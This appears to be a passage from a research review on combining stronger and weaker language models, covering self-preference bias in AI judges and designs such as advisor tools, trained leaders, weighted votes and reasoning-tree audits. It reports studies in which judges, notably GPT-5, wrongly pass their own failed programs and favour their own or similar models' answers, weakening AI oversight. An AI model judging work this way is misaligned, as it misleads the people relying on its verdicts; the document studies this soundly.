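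A weaker decider can choose its own wrong answers over its adviser's right ones less often than a stronger decider does, and still lose more accuracy. For example, if it is wrong on 40% of questions and its adviser is right on half of those, always taking the adviser's right answers would add 20 percentage points to its accuracy. If it chooses its own wrong answer in 35% of those cases, it loses seven of those points. Its group would then reach 73%, compared with 90.7% for the stronger decider's group, assuming neither decider gives up any right answers. The stronger model is still the better final decider, but it gains almost nothing from its adviser.

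Self-preference may not explain the whole loss. A decider that couldn't tell which of the two answers was right and picked one at random would still lose 2.5 of the five points on average.

### Is it bias, or a hard question?

An AI judge that could not solve a problem may also fail to recognise the correct answer, even when another model wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that much of the self-preference reported in earlier studies was actually this inability.

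Their control works by replacing the judge's answer. They start with a question that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right, and measure the probability that the judge chooses its own answer. They then keep the right answer but replace the judge's wrong one with a wrong answer from a different model. The judge has written neither of these, so it cannot be favouring itself. If several other models also got the question wrong, Roytburg and colleagues average over them. The evidence for self-preference is the difference:

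excess = probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing another model's wrong answer

For example, a judge that chooses its own wrong answers 60% of the time and other models' wrong answers 50% of the time has an excess of ten points. The other 50 points come from failing to recognise the right answer.

Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiments from four earlier papers, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference they measured. Half of the results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed no self-preference or a tendency in the opposite direction.

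The 10.4% is a share of the measured probability that judges choose their own worse answers. It does not mean that they are biased in about one case in ten. If that probability averages 40%, about four of those 40 percentage points are extra support that other models' worse answers would not have received. The effect also varies widely between judges.

| Probability of choosing the wrong answer | Maths, its own | Maths, another model's | General knowledge, its own | General knowledge, another model's |
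|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1% | 34.1% | 62.0% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | 25.2% | 65.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.1% | 49.6% | 53.9% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6% | 35.7% | 18.7% | 31.3% |

The smallest models showed little or no excess, while the largest often showed a substantial excess. This supports a weaker version of the finding that capable models favour their own answers when they are wrong. Qwen2.5 72B's excess of 20 points on maths is based on only 20 questions, but its excess on general knowledge, based on 50 questions, was almost as large.

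These figures divide the loss in the earlier example into two parts. With a 54.1% chance of choosing its own wrong answer, the decider would lose about 2.7 of the five recoverable points. It would lose 1.7 of them even if another model had written the wrong answer. Only the remaining point comes from self-preference. (The rate is lower than 86% partly because Roytburg and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities, while Chen and colleagues counted its verdicts.)

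A judge might also prefer its own response because it still rates the answer as correct, regardless of who wrote it. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues limited the control to responses that reached the same wrong answer as the judge's. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B still favoured their own responses by 8 to 13 points, averaged over the three kinds of task. Something in the response other than its final answer, such as its wording or reasoning, seems to influence these judges.

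The control had its most surprising effect on summaries, the task this research began with. GPT-4 showed the opposite of self-preference, choosing its own inferior summaries 47% to 49% of the time and other models' inferior summaries 67% to 70% of the time. This comparison is less exact than the one on maths, because GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and two summaries can both be worse than the reference but differ greatly in quality.

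Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference once they applied the control, though their tables are somewhat more encouraging. The excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 comparisons, including all five on general knowledge, but on maths it rose for three of the five judges. The tests with reasoning used different and much larger sets of questions, so the measured changes are imprecise.

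A designer needs to know why the decider rejects an adviser's correct answer, because the remedies differ. If the decider favours its own work, hiding authorship or having a panel of other models compare the answers may help. If it cannot tell which answer is right, hiding authorship will not help, and other models will help only if they can solve the problem or check the answers. The control suggests that failure to recognise the right answer is usually the larger problem.

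### Newer judges and more convincing mistakes

Some systems give the judge one answer and a list of yes-or-no criteria, called a rubric, instead of asking it which of two answers is better. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether using a rubric removes self-preference. They used twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both to write answers and to judge them.

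In one experiment, AI judges decided whether programs would pass particular software tests, so each verdict was objectively right or wrong. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, at 97%. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly say it would pass if GPT-5 had written the program as if an unrelated model had. The ratio was about 6 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for two of the three Gemma models.

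A ratio of 20 may be less serious than it sounds if GPT-5 rarely passed other models' failures. If it wrongly passed 1% of those, it would have passed 20% of its own. The ratio also doesn't measure how many failures GPT-5 had.

To check whether GPT-5's mistakes were simply harder to spot, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges assessed them. Within the three harder groups, GPT-5 was still 7 to 15 times as likely to pass its own failures. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent bias. Even GPT-5's result doesn't prove that the model favours its own work, because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it in the same way when judging the program.

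On a test of following instructions, self-preference was much weaker. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically significant. More reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on this test. Pombal and colleagues also had the open-weight judges choose directly between two answers, and found much stronger self-preference than with rubrics. A final decider makes the same kind of choice when it has to pick between its own answer and an adviser's.

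Capable models' mistakes can also mislead judges that did not write them. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) studied 35 versions of a coding agent, most of them built on different models, trying to fix 250 real software problems. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol, which could not run the fixes, judged whether each one worked. The more capable the agent, the more often the judges accepted its failed fixes, even when Li compared agents on the same problem. In a later check with eight versions of another agent, the correlation between an agent's capability and the judges' acceptance of its failed fixes was 0.94.

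Any judge, even a neutral one, may therefore find the mistakes of a group's strongest member the hardest to reject. This would put a weaker adviser at a disadvantage even if the final decider didn't favor its own answers. It may also explain some of the apparent self-preference in strong models, since their wrong answers are likely to be more convincing than those of weaker models.

### Telling a judge which answer is its own

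*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on a task designed to hide each model's writing style. Each model chose 20 story elements from a fixed, prewritten list of 200, so its selection contained none of its own words. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7.

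Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections among the best. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and each judge's strictness. They also excluded two judges that gave almost every selection the same few scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, effectively zero.

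They then labelled selections as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and some of the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, while the true author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Six raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the "other" label.

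The effect was smaller when judges scored written research proposals. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24, but it lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Such a label could decide a close contest, but probably not one with a clear winner. Chae and colleagues did not test questions with right and wrong answers, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

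The result without labels also does not rule out self-preference in ordinary use, because a list of story elements gives a judge far fewer clues that the work is its own than a full written answer does.

Many final deciders don't need a label to identify their own answer, because they gave it earlier in the same conversation where they read their advisers' responses. This fits the earlier findings that Gemma 3 12B held on to its first answer more firmly when it could see that answer, and that GPT-5 voted for itself more often when the prompt showed the models' names.

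### Not every judge favours itself

The average can be near zero even when individual judges are biased in opposite directions. In Chae and colleagues' experiment without labels, self-preference still varied considerably from judge to judge. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of variation among 20 models on 100 open-ended tasks.

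GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every response out of ten, and Yang and colleagues kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own responses with similarly scored ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues measured bias as how often a model chose its own response in both orders, minus how often it chose a given response in both orders when neither was its own.

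LongCat-Flash-Chat, a Chinese open-weight model, chose its own response 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, compared with a baseline of 42%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own responses, nine favoured those of others and three did neither. On average, the models favoured their own responses by only 1.7 points.

Llama 3.2 3B, one of the apparently neutral models, seemed neutral because its verdicts depended almost entirely on the order in which the responses appeared. It chose the same response in both orders less than 1% of the time, whether or not it had written one of them.

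Yang and colleagues' baseline only partly removes the effect of general preferences for length or style, although they say it removes it. A judge that likes long responses and also writes them will choose its own more often than the baseline predicts, even if it would like the same response just as much from another model. The pairs are also equal only in the opinion of GPT-5 and Gemini, so Claude's low rate could mean that it judges its own work harshly or that it disagrees with those two about what makes a response good. Still, the models differ enough that a designer shouldn't assume that the model in charge does or doesn't favour itself.

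### Judges and models that resemble them

A judge may also favour answers like its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reports that judges favour models that make similar mistakes to theirs. This would be a problem for a final decider whenever one adviser has the right answer and another shares the decider's mistake. Language models' errors are correlated, so this situation is common.

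The evidence is mixed on whether judges favour models from the same company. Pombal and colleagues report that judges were too generous to related models on both tests where verdicts could be checked objectively. They also tested answers to medical questions, using the majority verdict of five judges as the standard because they had no answer key. GPT-5 scored its own answers to these questions 4.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than its general leniency would predict, but it scored those of GPT-oss-120B, also from OpenAI, 1.5 points lower than predicted. The two Claude models favoured each other by about half a point, and the Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves or each other.

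Pombal and colleagues see a family effect among the Gemma judges, which gave Gemma 3 4B higher scores than they should have. But several unrelated judges also overrated that model, and Qwen3 30B did so by more than either of the larger Gemma models. The two larger Gemma models also gave each other slightly lower scores than predicted. The pattern looks more like many judges overrating a weak model's answers than like judges favoring their own family.

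Roytburg and colleagues also removed related models from the control group, which made little difference to the judges' excess preference for themselves. If judges strongly favoured related models, the excess should have grown, because including those models would have hidden some of it. A final decider is therefore unlikely to be much fairer, or much less fair, to its advisers if they all come from other companies.

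## Which arrangements make better use of weaker models?

A strong final decider wastes correct advice when it gives the advice too little weight, fails to identify the right answer, or favours its own. Designers can change who decides, train the decider, change how it compares answers, or replace it with a vote or a panel. These remedies are hard to compare because several published gains were measured against a majority vote or a weak model, not against the group's strongest member working alone.

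### The strongest model as adviser

Anthropic's advisor tool, released in April 2026, puts a cheaper model in charge and lets it ask a stronger one for help. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Advisor tool*, the cheaper model (the "executor") does the task and writes the final output. When the executor asks for help, the software sends the stronger model the whole conversation so far, including every tool result. The stronger model returns a plan or a correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long, and the executor continues. The stronger model therefore doesn't have to rely on a weaker model's summary, which could omit an important detail.

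In Anthropic's launch figures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its adviser scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software in nine programming languages. It also cost 11.9% less per task, probably because good advice helped it avoid some failed attempts. But the two runs also differed in setup, since Sonnet alone could think before acting, while Sonnet with an adviser had thinking turned off and a special prompt. The smaller Haiku 4.5 gained much more from an Opus adviser, rising from 19.7% to 41.2% on BrowseComp, but it still scored well below Sonnet alone.

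These launch figures do not include a score for Opus alone, so they cannot show whether the pair beat its stronger member. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* makes that comparison for newer models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder software test, Sonnet 5 with a Fable 5 adviser scored within 10% of Fable 5 alone at 63% of the price. The Decoder puts the pair at about 92% of Fable 5's score, with roughly one request for advice per task. Compared with using the stronger model alone, putting the weaker model in charge lost some accuracy. The arrangement saves money, but there is no evidence that it improves the group's judgment.

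Krohn's *Fable 5 as Advisor* gives the underlying scores as about 75% for Sonnet alone, 84% for the pair and 92% for Fable alone. On those figures, one consultation closed about half the gap between the two models. But R&D World (2026) lists Fable 5's launch score on the same benchmark as 80.0%, so the ratio is safer to rely on than the scores.

Anthropic also suggests telling the executor to give the advice "serious weight" but change course if a step fails in practice or a primary source contradicts the advice. If the executor's own evidence conflicts with the advice, it should raise the conflict with the adviser in another call instead of silently switching. These instructions guard against both overriding good advice and following bad advice.

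Anthropic's tests of the prompts mostly concern when the executor asks the adviser for help. A reminder to ask raised Haiku 4.5's success rate by about seven points, made no measurable difference to Sonnet's and slightly lowered Opus's. On tasks where the executor would normally have waited until its seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn, when the adviser has little to work with, was associated with a drop of three to four points.

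The tool requires the adviser to be at least as capable as the executor, so a weaker model cannot use it to pass knowledge to a stronger one. Chawla's *Advisor Strategy in Agents* describes research at UC Berkeley that comes closer. The researchers trained a small model to write advice for another model, which they left unchanged.

### Training the leader to use other models' answers

In *How to Train a Leader*, Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025) kept one model in charge but trained it to use its team's answers. The leader was Qwen2.5 7B, and its team was Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and another copy of Qwen2.5 7B. Each member answered the question, the leader read their answers and wrote its own, and the members then revised theirs. After five rounds, the leader's answer became the group's final answer.

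Training began with worked examples of a model catching and correcting its own mistakes. The leader then practised on questions that came with the team's answers, and earned a reward when its final answer was right. Estornell and colleagues removed questions on which at least 75% of the team's answers were right, so the leader practised mainly on cases where adopting the majority's answer was risky.

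The table separates the effect of training from the effect of having a team. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Leader | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 73.4% | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Untrained, with the team | 73.1% | 76.4% | 69.7% |
| Trained on questions only, working alone | 74.2% | 79.1% | 71.2% |
| Trained on questions only, with the team | 74.2% | 78.3% | 72.9% |
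| Trained with the team's answers, working alone | 75.7% | 85.5% | 72.9% |
| Trained with the team's answers, with the team | 78.2% | 88.2% | 76.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the leader getting better at solving problems on its own. On BIG-Bench Hard, training with the team's answers raised its solo accuracy by 12.2 points, and having the team present added 2.7 more. The untrained leader gained a similar 3.1 points from its team, but it did equally well without a team when it reviewed its own answer over several rounds.

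Even so, training with the team's answers seems to have taught the leader something about using advice. The leader trained this way scored 2.5 to 3.3 points higher with the team than alone on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and MATH, while the leader trained on questions alone gained 1.7 points on MATH and nothing on the other two. Both leaders had five rounds with the team and one attempt alone, so the extra rounds don't explain the difference.

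Estornell and colleagues also compared the leaders' performance by how many teammates were right. All the leaders did well when every teammate was right and much worse when few were. The trained leader's advantage was largest when few teammates were right, especially on BIG-Bench Hard. But it also did better than the other leaders when every teammate was wrong. Good use of advice can hardly explain that, so part of its advantage in the harder cases must come from its own ability.

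In another test, the leader saw the team's final answers, its reasoning or both. The leader usually did best with both. When it saw only one, reasoning generally helped more, but answers helped more on BIG-Bench Hard. Estornell and colleagues suggest that seeing the final answers can mislead the leader, while seeing only the reasoning encourages it to check the work.

Teammates of different kinds were more useful than copies of one model on two of the three tests. A leader trained and tested with three copies of Qwen scored 74.2% on MMLU and 81.6% on BIG-Bench Hard, below the leader with the mixed team. On MATH it scored 76.7%, about the same as the leader with the mixed team.

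The leader was no larger than its teammates, so these results do not show whether training would help a much stronger model use weaker models' answers. The method also needs questions with known answers and a model the designer can retrain.

### Picking one answer or blending them

An aggregator can pick one of the finished answers or write a new one that blends them. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that this choice determines whether a mixed team helps. Let *M* be the average quality of the team's answers and *O* the average quality of the best answer to each question. Let *s* be the picker's skill, where 0 means picking at random and 1 means always picking the best answer. Then

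quality of the chosen answer = *s* × *O* + (1 − *s*) × *M*

If *B* is the average quality of the strongest model working alone, the team beats it only when this is greater than *B*. Setting the two equal and solving for *s* gives the threshold:

*s*\* = (*B* − *M*) / (*O* − *M*)

For example, three models might be right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so that *M* is 80%. If at least one of them is right on 96% of questions, the threshold is 10/16, or 0.625. A picker with a skill of 0.5 would raise the team's accuracy to 88%, still below the strongest model's 90%, and one with a skill of 0.8 would raise it to 92.8%.

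Adding weaker models can make the picker's job harder. If a model that is right 50% of the time replaces the one that is right 70% of the time, and the ceiling stays at 96%, the threshold rises to about 0.74. The threshold would return to 0.625 only if the new model raised the ceiling to 100%.

The threshold restates the best-member baseline, because a picker that always chose the strongest model's answer would have a skill of exactly *s*\*. The formula therefore gives the skill a picker needs but doesn't identify which pickers have it.

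Maryanskyy and colleagues compared three ways of reaching a final answer on 42 tasks, including coding, fiction and ethical questions. In the first, a panel of Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the best answer. In the second, the team's members voted for the best one, and in the third, Sonnet blended all three answers. Judges compared the result with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 50% means the team did no better than Opus alone.

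| Team and method | Win rate, original panel | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, panel picks | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku, panel picks | 92.9% | 72.6% |
| Three copies of Opus, panel picks | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, members vote | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sonnet blends | 17.9% | 31.2% |

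The original panel's scores exaggerate the benefit of picking because the same judges chose the winning answers and then scored them. With independent judges, the first team's lead over an even result fell from 31 points to 11. Those judges also called many comparisons a tie, which counted as half a win. The tasks had no answer key, so all these figures measure AI judges' preferences, not accuracy. Opus also may not have been the strongest member on every task.

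Blending did badly, but this may be partly because Sonnet wrote the blended answers, which competed against an answer from Opus, a more capable model. A fairer test would have Opus write the blend. The members' vote may have failed because each member voted for its own answer, producing a three-way tie that the software broke at random.

Replacing GPT-5.4 with the much weaker Haiku raised the win rate. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to spot by contrast. They had not planned this comparison, and it does not show that Haiku contributed good answers. The win rate could have risen simply because the panel chose Opus or Gemini on tasks where it would otherwise have chosen GPT-5.4. The all-strong team also cost 2.5 times as much as the team with Haiku.

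The threshold may also help explain an earlier dispute over whether to mix different models or sample one model several times. In 2024, the developers of Mixture-of-Agents reported that blending different models' answers beat any single model. A 2025 paper reported better results from Self-MoA, which blends several answers from one model. Mixing models tends to improve the best available answer but lower the average quality, and a blend may make little use of the best answer. Maryanskyy and colleagues hypothesize that Mixture-of-Agents overcame this by refining its answers over several rounds, but their experiment did not reproduce either method exactly.

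### Weighting votes without an answer key

A vote can give stronger members more influence, but the designer must know how accurate each member is. Ai and colleagues estimate this from how often models agree. If errors are independent, accurate models will often agree, while a model that guesses will agree with the others only by chance. Their method finds the accuracies that best fit the observed agreement, then converts them into log-odds weights.

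Ai and colleagues also adapted a method for human groups in which people answer a question and predict how others will answer. The group chooses the answer that is more popular than predicted. For models, they calculated the predictions from answers to many questions, for example from how often one model answers A when another does. The original method did worse than a majority vote in theory and in simulations, because it gives less weight to expected agreement, and the models that agree most predictably are often the accurate ones. So they reversed it, comparing each answer's votes with the number expected if the other models had answered differently.

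Suppose two members are always right about a yes-or-no question and two guess at random. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. The original method picks the guessers' answer, because their agreement was less predictable. The reversed method picks the correct answer, because if either reliable member had answered differently, the other would have too. Across all questions, a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 87.5% of the time, the original method 75% and the reversed method 100%.

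The gains were smaller with real models. Ai and colleagues combined GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 on three tasks.

| Task | Majority vote | Estimated weights | Reversed prediction method | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which response people prefer | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.3% | 73.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 89.3% | 90.4% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Predicting who will drop out of a maternal health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

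Estimated weights beat the majority vote on every task, but they beat the strongest member by only about half a point on two tasks and lost to it on MMLU. Ai and colleagues consider the strongest member an unfair baseline, because identifying it requires an answer key. This objection is reasonable for a new kind of task, but designers who choose a final decider from benchmark scores already have a good idea which model is strongest.

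Adding four weaker models lowered the weighted vote's accuracy on all three tasks, for example from 90.4% to 88.6% on MMLU. Extra members should never lower accuracy if the weights are correct and errors are independent, so at least one of those conditions failed. Shared mistakes are a likely cause, since they distort the accuracy estimates. The estimated weights helped most on the 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option, but the weighted vote still got only 24.8% of them right, compared with 17.2% for the majority vote.

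Once the models have answered, the calculation takes only seconds. But it requires a large batch of questions and a fixed set of options, so it does not suit reports or other open-ended work.

### Checking where the arguments diverge

A vote ignores the members' reasoning, while a judge that reads several long answers may overlook the one step that matters. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that directs attention to that step. It splits each member's reasoning into steps and merges those that mean the same thing, producing a tree that branches wherever the members disagree.

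At each branching point, an auditor model reads the shared steps before the split and the next few steps of each branch. It checks their facts, arithmetic, logic and assumptions, follows the better-supported branch and repeats the process until it reaches an answer. For example, three members might calculate a subscription's yearly cost by multiplying the monthly price by 12, while a fourth multiplies by 11 because the first month is free. A vote would favour the three, but the auditor only has to check whether the offer includes a free month.

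An auditor can still be swayed by how many members support a branch, so Yang and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of right and wrong branches in which the number of supporters did not reliably indicate the right one.

In tests on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, across four team designs and four sets of questions, AgentAuditor scored on average about 3.2 points higher than a majority vote. In one debate design, the vote averaged 56.3%, an ordinary AI judge 55.9% and AgentAuditor 59.9%. Giving one model the final say helped in that design only when the model had a better way of comparing the answers. However, some of the gain may come from the auditor's training rather than from the tree.

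The most relevant questions are those where the majority was wrong but at least one member was right, so a majority vote scores zero. AgentAuditor picked the right answer on 65.4% of these questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on 81.8% in a set of competition maths problems. Overall accuracy on the two sets rose by only about three to six points, so either such questions were uncommon or AgentAuditor also rejected some correct majority answers.

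The tree depends on matching steps correctly, but the software merges steps whose meanings appear similar, so it could miss a disagreement over a single number. A wrong choice at an early branch can also rule out the right answer. To reduce that risk, the system can keep several branches open, though this takes more computation.

*AgentCDM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead has the final decider weigh the possible answers as competing hypotheses, a method based on a procedure for human analysts. The decider lists the answers, gathers evidence from its advisers, and marks each piece as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant for each answer. It then provisionally chooses the answer with the least evidence against it and tries to refute that answer before committing.

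Looking for contrary evidence matters because some evidence fits every answer. A fever is consistent with both flu and malaria, so it does little to distinguish them, while a negative malaria test counts against malaria. The procedure could also help a decider that favours its own answer, by making it consider the evidence against that answer too.

Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to follow this procedure. At first they rewarded it for right answers and for following the steps closely. They then gradually replaced the detailed instructions with simpler ones, so that the model would learn to work without the detailed ones.

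On MMLU-Pro, the trained decider was 22.5 points more accurate than Llama 3 8B alone and 29.3 points more accurate than Mistral 7B alone. These are weak baselines, because both are small, older models and neither was the decider. An ordinary decider that read the advisers' answers and analyses without a set method is a better comparison, and Zhao and colleagues report that the trained decider beat it too, along with models that followed the procedure without the training. But training on questions with known answers may also have made the decider better at answering such questions itself, as happened with Estornell and colleagues' leader.

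### Hidden names and panels of judges

Hiding who wrote each answer is the easiest way to reduce self-preference. Experiments by Tian and colleagues and by Chae and colleagues suggest that it helps, but neither shows whether it leads to more correct answers.

Hiding the names of the models behind each answer does little if the decider recognises its own style or wrote its answer earlier in the same conversation. A separate copy of the model, shown all the answers without names and in random order, would not have that earlier conversation to draw on. But names are also useful if some members are usually more accurate. The software could still use that information by hiding the names from the judges and then combining their verdicts with each member's past accuracy.

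A panel of models that did not write any of the answers removes direct self-preference. Maryanskyy and colleagues used such a panel but did not test a single judge in the same role, so their results do not show how much using several judges helped. The three judges differed widely when comparing the all-strong mixed team's chosen answers with those of Opus: Sonnet favoured the team 95.8% of the time, GPT-5 mini 75.6% and DeepSeek 59.5%. Their agreement on individual comparisons was barely better than chance.

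A designer who relied on only one of these judges could therefore have reached a very different conclusion about the team. Combining their judgments reduces the influence of any one model's preferences, but it cannot remove mistakes they all make.

### Matching the arrangement to the error

| Arrangement | Error it is meant to reduce | Main cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adviser, weaker decider | Bad plans and missed mistakes by a cheap model | Scored about 8% below Fable 5 alone in Anthropic's test, at 63% of the price |
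| Leader trained with its team's answers | Following wrong teammates or ignoring right ones | Retraining, questions with known answers and several rounds of discussion |
| Picking one answer | Loss of a good answer through blending | Extra calls to judges, and no way to combine partly right answers |
| Votes with estimated weights | Weak members outvoting stronger ones | A large batch of questions with fixed options, and errors that are not too similar |
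| Reasoning-tree audit | A wrong majority defeating a correct minority | An extra check at every split, and possibly training for the auditor |
| Weighing competing hypotheses | Settling on an answer without considering the evidence against it | Longer reasoning, and training in the method |
| Hidden names | Self-preference triggered by knowing the author | Almost free, but the judge cannot use a member's past record |
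| Panel of outside judges | Self-preference and the tastes of a single judge | Several extra models for each decision, which may share mistakes |
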